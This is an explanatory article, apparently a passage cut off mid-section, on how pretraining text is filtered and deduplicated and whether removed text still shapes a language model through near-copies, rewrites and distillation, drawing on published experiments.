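# Does text filtered out of pretraining data still shape a language model's behaviour?

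## How pretraining text is filtered, and what it means for removed text to have influence

A large language model acquires most of its knowledge during pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, when it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in trillions of tokens of text. Most of this text comes from the web, and before training begins, developers discard most of what they collect. They drop pages that look like spam or gibberish, duplicate pages, pages containing questions from the tests they will later use to grade the model, and sometimes pages on subjects they consider dangerous, such as biological weapons. A shorter stage called midtraining often follows pretraining, using selected text of higher quality or from a particular field.

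A model cannot learn directly from a page that was filtered out of its training data, but it may still learn the same thing from a copy on another site, a paraphrase, or the output of an older model that was trained on the page. How often this happens matters to anyone who relies on filtering to keep test scores valid or to keep a model from learning a dangerous skill.

### From web crawl to training set

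The usual raw material is Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *Olmo 3* (2025) gives an unusually full account of the pipeline used by the Allen Institute for AI, a research non-profit that releases its Olmo models together with their training data. The pipeline started from 104 Common Crawl snapshots, spanning 2013 to 2024 and holding 252.6 billion documents. The table lists the steps in the order the institute ran them.

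| Step | What it tests | What it removed |
|---|---|---|
| Address blocklist | Banned words in the web address (spam, adult sites) | 0.9% of the archive |
| Length | Very short or very long pages | 40.4% of the archive |
| Symbols | Too few letters and digits | 22.1% of the archive |
| Internal repetition | The same lines or phrases again and again | 12.5% of the archive |
| Line clean-up | Pages with nothing left once menus and number-heavy lines go | 2.8% of the archive |
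| Language | Pages a classifier does not recognise as English | 2.4% of the archive |
| Sentence rules | Many suspect sentences, such as strings of capitalised words | 3.7% of the archive |
| Exact deduplication | Identical documents | 67% of the remaining documents |
| Near-duplicate removal | Documents with mostly the same wording | 23% of the remaining documents |
| Passage deduplication | Repeated passages of 500 bytes or more | 14% of the remaining text |
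| Quality classifier | Score for resemblance to chosen good examples | The lowest 40% within each topic |

Language identification normally comes early. A small classifier predicts the language of each page, and the pipeline keeps the languages the developer wants. The Allen Institute ran this step late because it is slower than the rules, which had already removed most of the archive by then. When language identification runs first, it can remove more than any other step. *From Data to Device* (2026), which describes a German-first model for phones, reports that the German filter kept 0.83% of the 2.3 billion documents in one snapshot. The number of documents a step removes therefore depends on when it runs as well as how strict it is.

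Rule-based filters measure properties such as the number of words on a page, the share of characters that are letters, and how often a line recurs, without regard to meaning. Changing a threshold can add or remove billions of documents. *CuraWeb* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared two sets of rules on the same 39.1 billion documents. The conventional thresholds kept 32.6% of them. A looser set, which also exempted pages on mathematics, science and code from the rules, kept 87.3%. One conventional rule rejects any page where letters make up less than 80% of the characters, and it had been deleting pages full of formulas.

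A quality classifier is a small model that developers train to tell good text from ordinary text, so its scores depend on what they choose as good. The Allen Institute chose instruction-and-answer pairs, explanations from a Reddit forum and chatbot conversations, and used a sample of general web text as the contrast. It then dropped the lowest-scoring 40% of each topic and repeated the top 5% up to seven times. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on six open models from the Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi, describes a more lenient method in which three classifiers score each page and the highest score counts, so a page lands in a low tier only if it scores low on all three.

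Deduplication compares each text with the rest of the collection. Identical documents produce the same hash, a short code computed from the text. For near-duplicates, which share most of their wording, developers use MinHash, a quick estimate of how many short runs of tokens two documents have in common. All five web pipelines that *CORTEX* (2026) compares include some form of deduplication. Deduplication cut the Allen Institute's collection from 38.7 billion documents to 9.7 billion, but it is meant to preserve content by keeping one copy of each document. After quality selection and topic rebalancing, 3.15 billion web documents contributed at least one token to the training of Olmo 3, about one in eighty of those in the archive.

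Decontamination removes questions that come from benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. The usual method looks for shared n-grams, runs of n consecutive tokens that appear in both a training document and a test item. The *K2-Horizon* developers used runs of eight tokens and deleted a document when its overlap with a test item passed a set score. They scanned for 208 benchmarks and removed matches for the 18 on which they report results, which deleted at most 0.026% of the documents in any dataset. The Allen Institute concentrated on data from midtraining and later, reasoning that models memorize most strongly near the end of training.

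Safety filters are instead meant to keep a model from learning dangerous knowledge or unwanted behaviour. Developers publish little about how they work. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, reviewed 55 technical reports and sorted the methods for keeping out harmful content into eight kinds, including word lists, blocklists of sites and toxicity classifiers. They found no mention of a method for ten models, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3. They also ran seven filters on samples of Common Crawl. The word lists and toxicity classifiers removed between 0.1% and about 4% of the sentences that named a person, while two quality filters removed between 11% and 45%. Filters against dangerous knowledge can also remove a lot of text. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, cite a filter for hazardous biology that discarded over 8% of the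 training data.

### Counterfactual influence

*L20-Edu-135M* (2026), which describes a small model, reports keeping 2.96 million of 9.65 million candidate records. This count doesn't show how filtering affected the model's behaviour. The paper doesn't credit any single filter with a gain in test scores, because its developers trained no matching model without that filter.

The comparison they lacked is the basis of counterfactual influence. Write D for a collection of text, S for a set of texts within it, and M(D) for the model that a fixed training recipe produces from D. Let q be some measurable behaviour, such as the score on a biology exam. Then:

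influence of S on q = average q of M(D) − average q of M(D without S)

Each average covers repeated training runs, because two runs on the same data still differ in their random starting weights and the order of the text.

In *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) applied this idea to single documents. For each of three datasets, they trained 400 small models, each on a random quarter of about two million documents. Roughly 100 models had therefore trained on any given document, and 300 had not. They then compared the share of the document's tokens that each group predicted correctly. For an old press report in capital letters, accuracy was 65 percentage points higher in the models that had trained on it. For a notice about new stock options at one company, the gap was under 4 points. The dataset contained near-identical notices about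 other companies, so models that had not trained on this notice could still learn its wording.

Training hundreds of models is infeasible at commercial scale. An estimate from just one model trained with the text and one trained without it is still unbiased, as *TRAP* (2026) points out, but it is noisy because it also reflects random differences between the two training runs.

A small difference may mean that the model learned nothing from the text. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the hardest documents had low scores because even the models trained on them predicted them badly. A small difference may also mean that the model learned the same thing from other documents, as with the stock-option notices. A developer who deleted the text to keep its content out of the model should worry only about the second explanation.

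A text filtered out before training cannot directly change the model's weights. For each batch of training text, a program measures how badly the model predicted each next token and computes the gradient, the direction in which to change each weight to reduce the error. Another program, the optimizer, then changes the weights. A document that appears in no batch contributes nothing to the error or the gradient. If M(D without S) still behaves as though it had trained on S, the cause must be something else that did affect the model, either other texts with the same content or a decision that somebody made with S in mind. Call those other texts R. The content that survives the filter influences the model through R, and measuring that influence directly would require another model trained without S or R.

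### Routes by which removed text can return

No filter catches everything it targets, and the model trains on the documents that get through. One reason is that filters generally pass or reject whole documents, but Shilov and colleagues note that unwanted content often sits inside otherwise harmless ones.

Near-duplicates get through because the test for them has a threshold. In *Olmo 3*, the Allen Institute aimed to catch documents whose sets of token runs overlap by about 80%, and a copy that overlaps less counts as a separate document. To save computation, it also split the collection into 32 parts and searched each part separately, so it never compared near-copies in different parts. Li and colleagues also found remaining near-duplicates among pages that the crawler had fetched on different dates, with small updates in between.

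Semantic duplicates have the same content in different words, so tests for shared wording cannot detect them. These tests can also miss pages built on a template. After ordinary deduplication, Li and colleagues still found clusters of up to hundreds of thousands of pages built on a single template, such as salary calculators for each American state. Decontamination has the same weakness. *K2-Horizon* acknowledges that its search will not find paraphrased or translated test questions.

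Developers themselves now produce rewritten web text on a large scale. For midtraining, the Allen Institute used Alibaba's Qwen3 model to rewrite a collection of mathematical web pages into 5.6 billion tokens. If a filter later removes an original page, the rewritten version may stay because its wording is different.

Distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, gives removed text a wider route to influence, because the other model may have learned from text that the new developer would have filtered out. About 10 trillion of the 22 trillion tokens in the main *K2-Horizon* corpus are synthetic, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b generated a large part of them. A developer can filter such outputs but usually cannot inspect the other model's training data. Developers also pick up model outputs without seeking them, from ordinary web pages and published logs of chatbot conversations.

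Developers make some choices before filtering. They build the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, from the frequencies of character strings in a sample of text. A string that was common in the sample can keep its own token even if filters later remove every page that contained it. *Olmo 3*'s tokenizer derives from one of OpenAI's, so it reflects text that the Allen Institute never collected. The institute also chose its first set of topic proportions by running experiments on another organisation's web corpus, so those documents influenced the final mixture whether or not they were in it.

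### Effects of absence

Removing a kind of text can also change behaviour because the model lacks something it would otherwise have learned. Stranisci and Hardmeier cite earlier work in which filtering toxic text out of pretraining made models worse at recognising toxicity. The formula for counterfactual influence captures this loss, but persistence is the opposite case, in which the filtered model still has what the deleted text would have taught it.

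Developers usually train for a fixed number of tokens, so when they remove text S, they replace it with other pages or with repeats of the remaining text. Part of any change in behaviour may then come from the replacement, which can make the effect of removing S hard to isolate. Careful experimenters keep the amount of training equal and report what replaced S.

### Recall, precision and missed text

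Recall and precision measure how well a filter works. Recall is the share of the target text that the filter removes, and precision is the share of the removed text that is target text.

A hypothetical collection of 15 trillion tokens contains 15 billion (0.1%) about a dangerous topic. Its filter has a recall of 98% and a precision of 44%, the figures that Shilov and colleagues quote for the biology filter mentioned above. The filter catches 14.7 billion of the dangerous tokens. Since these are only 44% of what it removes, it removes about 33 billion tokens in total (14.7 billion / 0.44), and nearly 19 billion of those are harmless. The remaining 2% of the dangerous text, 300 million tokens, goes into training.

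The filter greatly reduces the proportion of dangerous text, from one token in a thousand to about one in fifty thousand. But the model still trains on the equivalent of 3,000 books on the topic, at 100,000 tokens per book. Experiments that let known amounts of text past a filter can test how much a model learns from what remains.

Precision depends on how common the target text is. If the dangerous topic in the example were a tenth as common and the filter wrongly removed harmless text at the same rate, precision would fall from 44% to about 7%. A developer can raise recall by lowering the threshold for removal, but the filter then also removes more harmless text, some of which may be needed for legitimate medicine or biology. Recall is estimated from a labelled sample, so it leaves out dangerous text that the labellers failed to recognise.

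### What different kinds of evidence can establish

Researchers can measure counterfactual influence directly by training one model with the rejected text and another without it. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) does this for five filters. Such experiments are expensive, which keeps them small, and a result for a whole filter does not show which documents caused it.

Memorization experiments test whether a model can reproduce a particular passage. They provide strong evidence about copies and near-copies, but much weaker evidence about skills or attitudes that a model picks up from many texts at once. Contamination audits search training data for test questions, including reworded ones. Finding a question shows that it was in the data, but not that it raised the model's score. The Allen Institute found all of GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, in its midtraining data, and its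 model did better on the test after the institute removed those questions from the data.

When researchers deliberately let a chosen fraction of the target text past a filter, they know exactly how much of it the model received. Real pipelines don't provide this figure. But the artificial errors are often random, whereas a real classifier tends to miss the same kinds of text every time. Training models from scratch on safety-filtered data tests a more realistic filter. If such a model still answers a dangerous question, it may have learned the answer from text the filter missed, or inferred it from harmless science.

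Data attribution methods estimate which training texts caused a given behaviour, and they can be used on an existing model. Confirming their estimates requires removing those texts and retraining the model. The methods also search only the model's own training set, so they cannot trace an answer back to the data used to train a teacher model. Experiments on rewriting, teacher models and labels can show that indirect influence from removed text is possible, but not how large it is in commercial training.

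Traces of a text in released models are evidence about systems that people use. One such trace is the ability to complete a canary string, a unique code that authors put in a document to ask developers not to train on it. Because most developers keep their training data secret, an outsider who finds a trace can seldom tell whether a filter missed the text, a filter removed it but left another copy, or no filter was applied.

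## Training with and without the rejected text

Developers usually choose a filter by training small models on the same corpus with and without the filter, then comparing their test scores. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), which documents a public collection of 15 trillion tokens of English web text, describes more than 70 models from such comparisons. Each had 1.71 billion parameters (adjustable numbers, also called weights), and all the models in a comparison trained on the same number of tokens. For each version of the data, FineWeb's developers trained two models on different random samples and averaged their scores on eight benchmarks.

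Filtering usually raised test scores. Basic rules about language, repetition and adult sites improved the average. A much stricter filter, which kept only pages a classifier rated educational, cut the collection to 1.3 trillion tokens. It raised scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, from 33% to 37%, and on ARC, a school science test, from 46% to 57%. *TBDFiltering* (2026) reports gains on eight tasks from another filter, using Gemma 3 models trained from scratch on 172 billion tokens.

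Since other pages took the place of the rejected ones, these gains do not show that the rejected pages did any harm.

### How a quality classifier selects text

Many of the strictest filters use a classifier, as the educational filter does. GPT-3 and the first Llama models relied on classifier-based quality filtering, which Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026) examined in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*. It works as follows:

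1. The developer picks a trusted set, a small collection of good documents. One of the trusted sets in the study was OpenOrca, about three million instructions with answers from language models.
2. A small language model turns each document into an embedding, a list of numbers (384 here) that is similar for documents with similar content.
3. The developer takes equal numbers of embeddings from the trusted set and the crawl, and trains a classifier to tell which source each came from. The classifier gives any document a score between 0 and 1.
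4. The developer scores the crawl, keeps the top fraction and discards the rest.

The researchers trained 350-million-parameter models on selections from RedPajama-V2, a web collection of 32 trillion tokens, varying the trusted set and the fraction of text they kept. Every selection was large enough that no model had to repeat text. Accuracy on the easier part of ARC generally rose as the filter became stricter, but it fell at the strictest settings when the trusted set consisted of mathematical web pages, probably because the remaining pages were too specialised.

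In most cases, light filtering improved a model's prediction of the trusted set, but strict filtering made it worse, even while test scores were still rising. With OpenOrca, the strictest filters produced models that predicted the trusted set worse than a model trained on the unfiltered crawl. The exception to this pattern was a filter that used the ARC questions as its trusted set. These results do not fit the usual explanation for the higher scores, which is that the filter finds pages resembling the trusted set. If it did, a model trained on those pages should also become better at predicting the trusted documents.

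The explanation that Nait Saada and colleagues give starts from what the classifier learns. Write T(x) for how common a document like x is in the trusted set, and C(x) for how common it is in the crawl. An ideal classifier gives the score:

s(x) = T(x) / (T(x) + C(x))

Suppose one kind of page makes up 2% of the trusted set and 1% of the crawl, while a rarer kind makes up 0.5% of the trusted set and 0.05% of the crawl. The common kind scores 0.67 and the rare kind 0.91. A strict filter keeps the rare kind and rejects the common kind, although the common kind makes up more of the trusted set. The filter rejects pages that look like ordinary web text, even if many trusted documents look like that too.

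To check this, the researchers split one trusted set into tenths by score. As the filter became stricter, models got steadily better at predicting the top tenth and much worse at predicting the bottom tenth. The top tenth also had more in common with the science test. Further training on it improved a larger model's ARC score, but training on the same number of tokens from the whole trusted set did not. So the filter raised test scores by removing noise, including noise in the trusted set.

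They also report that filtered text can be better than the trusted set even when the trusted set is large enough to train on. They used OpenOrca to select 20% of the crawl as a new trusted set, and a model trained on it reached 50.1% accuracy. A second classifier, which used the new set as its trusted examples, selected the top 1% of pages, and a model trained on those reached 53.8%. But the new trusted set was itself filtered web text, so the test mainly shows that a second, stricter filter improved on the first, not that filtered web pages are better than a large hand-picked collection.

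Another of their experiments bears more directly on what a model loses when a filter rejects text. They first degraded some documents by shuffling the tokens. Models trained on cleaner mixtures generally predicted the dirtier mixtures better than models trained on the dirtier mixtures themselves. This pattern disappeared when they used the classifier's scores to sort real web pages. Training on high-scoring pages was not a general substitute for training on low-scoring ones. This suggests that the scores partly reflect subject and style, and that models learn things from rejected pages that they don't learn from accepted ones.

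### When the removed pages are better than the kept ones

*The FineWeb Datasets* describes a case in which deduplication made part of a collection worse. The developers ran MinHash across all 96 Common Crawl snapshots, working from newest to oldest, and dropped pages from older snapshots if they closely matched a page in a newer one. This removed up to 90% of the text in the oldest snapshots. The full collection shrank to 4 trillion tokens, yet a model trained on a sample of it did little better than one trained on data that had not been deduplicated.

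To find out why, the developers examined a single snapshot from late 2013. They trained one model on the 31 billion tokens that deduplication had kept, and another on text it had removed. The removed text came to about 460 billion tokens, or 171 billion after removing duplicates within the snapshot. The model trained on the removed text scored higher. The developers also read samples and found more advertisements, lists of keywords and badly formatted pages in the text that deduplication had kept.

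The order of processing explains this. A page that stayed online for years also appeared in later snapshots, so the procedure deleted its 2013 copy. Pages that disappeared soon after 2013 had no later copy, so their 2013 copies were kept. The developers then deduplicated each snapshot separately, which left 20 trillion tokens and led to clearly better test scores. The experiment measured the quality of the deleted copies but not the effect of losing their content, because newer copies of those pages were still in the collection.

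The number of copies a page has can therefore indicate its quality. Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, using a web dataset that a classifier had already filtered. They kept one copy of each document that had at least seven near-copies, which discarded over 96% of the documents. A model trained on the documents they kept averaged 45.8 on 22 tasks, compared with 41.7 for a model trained on a sample in which every distinct document was equally likely to be included.

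However, pages with more copies are not always better. *FineWeb2* (2025), which extends the FineWeb method to over 1,000 languages, reports that its quality rules rejected an unusually high share both of French pages that never recurred and of those that recurred most. Its developers kept one copy of each page, grouped the pages by how often they had recurred, and repeated those in the best groups up to ten times. This generally raised scores, even in languages where deduplication alone had little effect.

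### Whether more computing power changes the result

A strict filter leaves less text, so a developer with a lot of computing power has to train on the same pages repeatedly. Fang and colleagues asked whether the filter is still worthwhile in that case. They compared RefinedWeb, a dataset built using rules, to DCLM-Baseline, the 10% of RefinedWeb that a quality classifier scored highest. They trained some models on one pass through RefinedWeb and others on ten passes through DCLM-Baseline, so both groups trained on the same number of tokens.

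Ten passes through the strictly filtered text gave better results than the more loosely filtered text at every computing budget tested. This required stronger weight decay, a training setting that keeps weights small and makes a model less likely to memorize its data. At 12.6 billion parameters, doubling the weight decay raised the ten-pass score from 0.489 to 0.523. A single pass through ten times as much DCLM-Baseline text scored 0.550. Repetition therefore lowered the score, but by less than switching to the looser filter did.

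The models trained on RefinedWeb saw each page only once and might have learned more by seeing it again. The researchers expect that when text is much scarcer than computing power, a few passes through the larger dataset will beat many passes through the smaller one. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* tests this case by training models on each dataset for as long as that helps and comparing the best results.

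Its main experiment uses a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and five filtered versions of that sample. The filters range from a check for common English words, which keeps 50% of the text, to the full DCLM-Baseline method, which keeps 2.1%. The researchers measured loss, which is lower when a model predicts text better, on three collections of filtered or synthetic text. These collections resemble the filtered versions more than the raw crawl, so the measure did not obviously favour the unfiltered sample.

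The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did worse on the raw sample than on most of the filtered versions, however long it trained. Models with 330 million parameters or more did better on the filtered versions at first, but they exhausted those versions sooner, and the raw sample eventually gave the best result. The rejected text contained useful information that smaller or briefly trained models could not extract.

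The sample was tiny, and the strictest filter left only about 14 million tokens of it, so the shortage of data could explain much of the result. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison with RefinedWeb on samples of up to 10 billion tokens. On the smallest sample, a one-billion-parameter model needed about one pass through the raw text to overtake its counterpart trained on filtered text. It needed three passes at 2 billion tokens and ten at 10 billion. Larger models needed fewer passes.

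They estimate from this trend that the unfiltered crawl, at 240 trillion tokens, would become the better choice at about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. They put the largest known training runs at around 5 × 10²⁶, about 2,000 times less. The estimate is uncertain because the full crawl is 24,000 times larger than the largest sample they tested and contains far more duplicates than a small random sample does. But it is consistent with the finding by Fang and colleagues that filtering is worthwhile at present training scales.

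Work on models that match images with captions suggests the same thing. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) filtered a pool of 128 million image-text pairs and trained models at four budgets, up to 640 million pairs. If a filter keeps a tenth of the pool, a model trained at the largest budget sees each pair 50 times. According to Fang and colleagues, the unfiltered pool did better in this case. The benefit of a filter therefore depends on how much training a developer can do relative to the amount of text that remains.

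### Different kinds of junk

*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* also describes attempts to damage models with deliberately bad text. In one test, the researchers added documents of random letter strings to their sample. In another, they added real web pages with the words shuffled, in amounts up to eight times the original sample. Both hurt the smallest models but did less damage to larger ones. At 330 million parameters, models trained with shuffled pages eventually did better than models trained without them, except at the largest amount, where the loss was still falling when training stopped.

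A shuffled page still contains information about which words occur together. A sentence about Paris and France, for example, links the two names whatever order its words are in. Random strings contain no such information, but a large model can learn to recognise them and treat them separately from normal text.

The paper supports this explanation with a simple linear model. The model has to learn k tasks whose inputs are completely distinct, and its rank r limits how many independent patterns it can store. Each task contributes a pattern, and the patterns together have strengths σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σₖ. The lowest error the model can reach, beyond unavoidable noise, is:

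excess error = σ²ᵣ₊₁ + … + σ²ₖ

If r is at least k, the sum is zero, and learning the junk takes nothing away from the useful tasks. A smaller model can't learn all the patterns. Real language models are not linear, so this only illustrates how size could matter.

The argument fails for junk that looks like good text. A model trained on many well-written pages that name Copenhagen as the capital of France would probably learn the error, whatever its size. To look for such pages, the researchers used GPT-5-mini to compare web pages with exam questions in four subjects. Pages that supported the correct answer outnumbered pages that contradicted it by more than ten to one. The check covered only a few subjects with rare keywords, and false claims may be more common elsewhere.

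Toxic text is a different case because a developer may want a model to recognise it without producing it. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained one-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of clean web text plus posts from 4chan, an online forum known for abusive content. They varied the share of 4chan text from 0% to 25% and trained each version twice. They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. The table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on ToxiGen, a set of prompts about minority groups.

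| Treatment after pretraining | Clean text only | With 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Prompt asking for respectful answers | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning on good examples | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Preference training (DPO) | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

To steer a model, the researchers find a direction in its internal activity that corresponds to toxicity, and push the activity away from it while the model writes. Models trained on 4chan text were more toxic than models trained without it when neither was treated, but less toxic when both were, and the gap was largest for steering. Strong steering made the models worse at predicting ordinary text, especially those trained on 4chan, so weak steering was the better compromise. Once 4chan text exceeded about 10% of the training data, its benefit for steering began to shrink.

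Li and colleagues suggest that a model with few toxic examples represents toxicity along nearly the same direction as unrelated concepts, so that suppressing one disturbs the others. They define the entanglement of a concept as its largest overlap with any other:

entanglement of i = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, over all other concepts j

Here vᵢ is the unit-length direction for concept i. In a tiny model trained on artificial sequences, the entanglement of a rare pattern fell sharply as its share of the data grew. In the larger models, simple classifiers applied to their internal activity detected toxicity slightly more accurately after training on 4chan. This fits the explanation, although the study did not measure entanglement in the larger models directly. Adding 4chan text also increased total training, which could explain part of any gain in general ability.

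Training on tweets produced a much more negative result. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) continued training four finished models on Twitter posts, using about 1.2 million tokens in the main comparison. They defined junk in two ways. Under one definition, junk posts were short and very popular, and the comparison posts were long and had no likes, replies or shares. Under the other, GPT-4o-mini sorted posts by content, and sensational or superficial ones counted as junk.

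Llama 3 8B scored 77.2% on the harder part of ARC when it was asked to write out its reasoning and had been trained on neither short, popular posts nor long, ignored ones. It scored 57.2% after training on the short, popular posts and 72.1% after training on the long, ignored ones. Most of its errors came from answering without reasoning. Training on sensational posts lowered the score to 67.7%, a smaller drop than the short, popular posts caused, and replacing a fifth of the sensational posts with better ones brought it back to 77.6%.

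Popularity alone lowered the reasoning score by 16.6 points, while length alone lowered it by 10.0. A quality filter that uses only the text could not detect popularity directly. Even after fine-tuning on nearly five times as many tokens of ordinary instructions, the model remained 17.3 points below its original reasoning score.

This is consistent with the finding that large models tolerate junk in pretraining. Xing and colleagues added the junk at the end of training, and in the worst case used only junk at that stage. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* mixed junk with normal text from the start. Even the better tweets made Llama 3 more likely to follow harmful instructions, so part of the damage came from continuing to train a finished model on tweets of any kind. A direct comparison would mix the same tweets into pretraining from the start, which neither study did.

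### What a model lacks after filtering

In the 4chan experiment, the model's ability to recognise toxic statements improved steadily as the share of 4chan text rose, so a developer who filters out toxic text to get a polite model may get one that is worse at moderating abuse. Li and colleagues also cite experiments by Longpre and colleagues in which such filtering lowered scores in most areas of question answering. Developers who filter for safety want a similar loss of knowledge, but only in the dangerous subject.

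Quality filters create unintended gaps in training data. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) examines a filter like GPT-3's, which used Wikipedia, books and news as examples of good text. The researchers ran it on articles from American high school newspapers, and it favoured those from schools in wealthier, better-educated and urban areas, according to *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024). *AboutMe* (2024) extended this audit to ten filters for quality and English, using web pages where people describe themselves.

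The direction of the bias varies between filters. In tests by Stranisci and Hardmeier, a list of offensive words removed 4.2% of the sentences that named Western women and 2.3% of those that named Western men. A quality filter modelled on pages linked from Reddit instead removed more of the sentences about Western men (44.6%) than of those about Western women (33.1%).

*FineWeb2* covers 1,868 combinations of language and script. In 70% of them, more than half of the documents that remain come from sites related to the Bible or Wikipedia. This is partly because little else is online in these languages, and partly because the language classifier learned to recognise many of them mainly from Bible translations, so it may miss other kinds of writing.

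These audits count what filters remove, not how models then behave. Evidence about behaviour is strongest for broad subjects. FineWeb's developers found that the threshold for their educational filter involved a trade-off between performance on exam-style questions and on tests such as HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday situation. They chose a middle threshold as the best compromise. To learn whether a model understands rural American students less well because a filter rejected their newspapers, researchers would have to train matched models with and without those articles and test both on similar writing.

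## Memorization experiments: deleting exact copies leaves near-copies

Memorization experiments test single passages, whereas experiments with whole filters measure broad effects, such as changes in exam scores. Researchers give a model the opening of a passage and check whether the model reproduces the rest word for word.

When a model can continue a passage that researchers deleted before training, it is usually because a near-copy remained in the training data. This happens often when deduplication looks only for exact copies.

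### How deduplication works

*Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) describes two methods that developers still use. One removes exact repeats of at least 50 tokens, wherever they occur. A program joins all the documents into one long sequence, then sorts every position alphabetically by the text that starts there. For the word "banana", the sorted list, called a suffix array, is "a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na", "nana". The neighbours "ana" and "anana" begin with the same three letters, which shows that "ana" occurs twice. In a training set, the program looks for neighbours that begin with the same 50 or more tokens and deletes the repeated passage from one of the two documents. Sorting puts repeats next to each other, so the program doesn't have to compare every pair of documents.

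A small edit can defeat this method. If two pages share a 90-token paragraph except for one word near the middle, their longest exact match is about 45 tokens, which is too short to trigger deletion, so both copies stay.

The other method, MinHash, treats each document as a set of n-grams, which in this study were runs of five tokens. The similarity s of documents A and B is the number of n-grams they share, divided by the number that occur in at least one of them:

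s = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Calculating this for every pair of documents would take too long, so the program estimates it. A hash function assigns each n-gram an effectively random number, and the program records the smallest number in each document. Each n-gram in the two documents is equally likely to have the smallest number overall. If the n-gram that has it occurs in both documents, the recorded numbers match. The chance of a match is therefore s.

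The program repeats this with many hash functions and divides the results into b bands of r numbers each. It compares two documents only if all r numbers match in at least one band. The chance that a given band matches is sʳ, so the chance that none of them does is (1 − sʳ)ᵇ. This gives:

chance of comparison = 1 − (1 − sʳ)ᵇ

Suppose there are 14 bands of eight numbers and two documents have a similarity of 0.8. Each band matches with probability 0.8⁸, or about 0.17. The chance that all 14 fail is 0.83¹⁴, or about 0.08, so the program has a 92% chance of comparing the documents. The table shows how quickly this chance falls as similarity decreases, and includes the stricter setting that Lee and colleagues used.

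| Similarity of the two documents | 14 bands of 8 | 450 bands of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.8 | 92% | 99.5% |
| 0.75 | 77% | 76% |
| 0.7 | 56% | 30% |
| 0.6 | 21% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 5% | under 0.1% |

Using more bands with more numbers in each makes the cut-off sharper, but the method still misses pairs just below it. Light editing is enough to bring a copy's similarity down to that level. Suppose somebody copies a page and changes every twentieth token. Each change alters the five five-token runs that contain it, so a quarter of the runs no longer match. The similarity is then 0.75 / 1.25, or 0.6, although 95% of the tokens are the same. The looser setting would compare this pair about one time in five, and the stricter one about one time in sixty.

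MinHash also misses a passage, such as a quotation, that appears in two otherwise different documents. Exact-substring deduplication catches such passages, so some developers run both.

### How much deduplication reduces memorization

Lee and colleagues tested both methods on C4, a collection of 360 million web documents whose creators had already removed repeated paragraphs. Even so, 7% of its tokens were in passages of 50 tokens or more that also appeared elsewhere in C4. One 61-word sentence appeared more than 61,000 times. Many of the near-copies were machine-generated pages, such as flight advertisements that differed only in the cities and dates.

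The researchers then trained three models with 1.5 billion parameters: one on the original collection, one on the version deduplicated with MinHash and one on the version with exact-substring deduplication. They had each model write 100,000 samples without a prompt and counted the tokens that belonged to a 50-token passage copied from the training data. After one pass through the data, these tokens made up 1.9% of the output of the model trained on the original collection, 0.19% for the MinHash version and 0.14% for the exact-substring version.

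This roughly tenfold drop shows the effect of reducing repetition, not of removing a text completely. When prompted with passages that had duplicates before deduplication, the deduplicated models still copied the original continuation more often than they did for passages that had always been unique. Lee and colleagues suggest that stricter deduplication may be needed to eliminate such copying.

Deduplication has helped much less in other models. *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2023) compares two versions of Pythia, a family of research models. One version was trained on the Pile, a public text collection, and the other on a deduplicated copy of it. The models trained on the deduplicated copy memorized only slightly less. They went through their smaller dataset one and a half times, which may have offset some of the benefit.

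*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) measured how memorization depends on the number of copies. The researchers sampled passages that occurred between two and 900 times in the Pile, and prompted GPT-Neo models, which had trained on it, with the start of each passage. A passage counted as memorized if the model produced its last 50 tokens exactly. The models rarely memorized passages with only a few copies, and the share they memorized rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of copies. Deduplication reduced memorization of moderately repeated passages, but not of those repeated more than about 100 times. One reason is probably that text with hundreds of exact copies tends to have many near-copies too, which deduplication leaves behind.

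To check how many completions were good predictions rather than memorized text, Carlini and colleagues also gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which was trained on a different dataset. It completed about 6% of the passages, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size. The passages GPT-2 completed were mostly number sequences, repeated words and common phrases. Some deleted text will therefore always seem memorized, because almost any language model could complete it.

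### Deleting memorized passages and retraining

Deduplication experiments leave at least one copy of each passage in the data. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, removed every copy they could find. They proceeded as follows:

1. They trained a model from scratch on 33.6 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu, the part of FineWeb that passed its educational filter.
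2. They gave the model the first 25 tokens of every training document. If it produced exactly the next 25, they added the 50-token passage to a list of memorized text.
3. They deleted the listed passages from the whole training set. The weakest filter removed only exact 50-token matches. The stronger filters moved a 50-token window across the data and deleted its contents if they shared any run of 20, 10 or 5 tokens with a listed passage.
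4. They trained a new model from scratch on the remaining text and repeated the test on the listed passages.

They did this for four model sizes, from 350 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The smallest model memorized about 77,000 passages and the largest about 176,000. The table shows the share of these passages that the retrained models still completed exactly.

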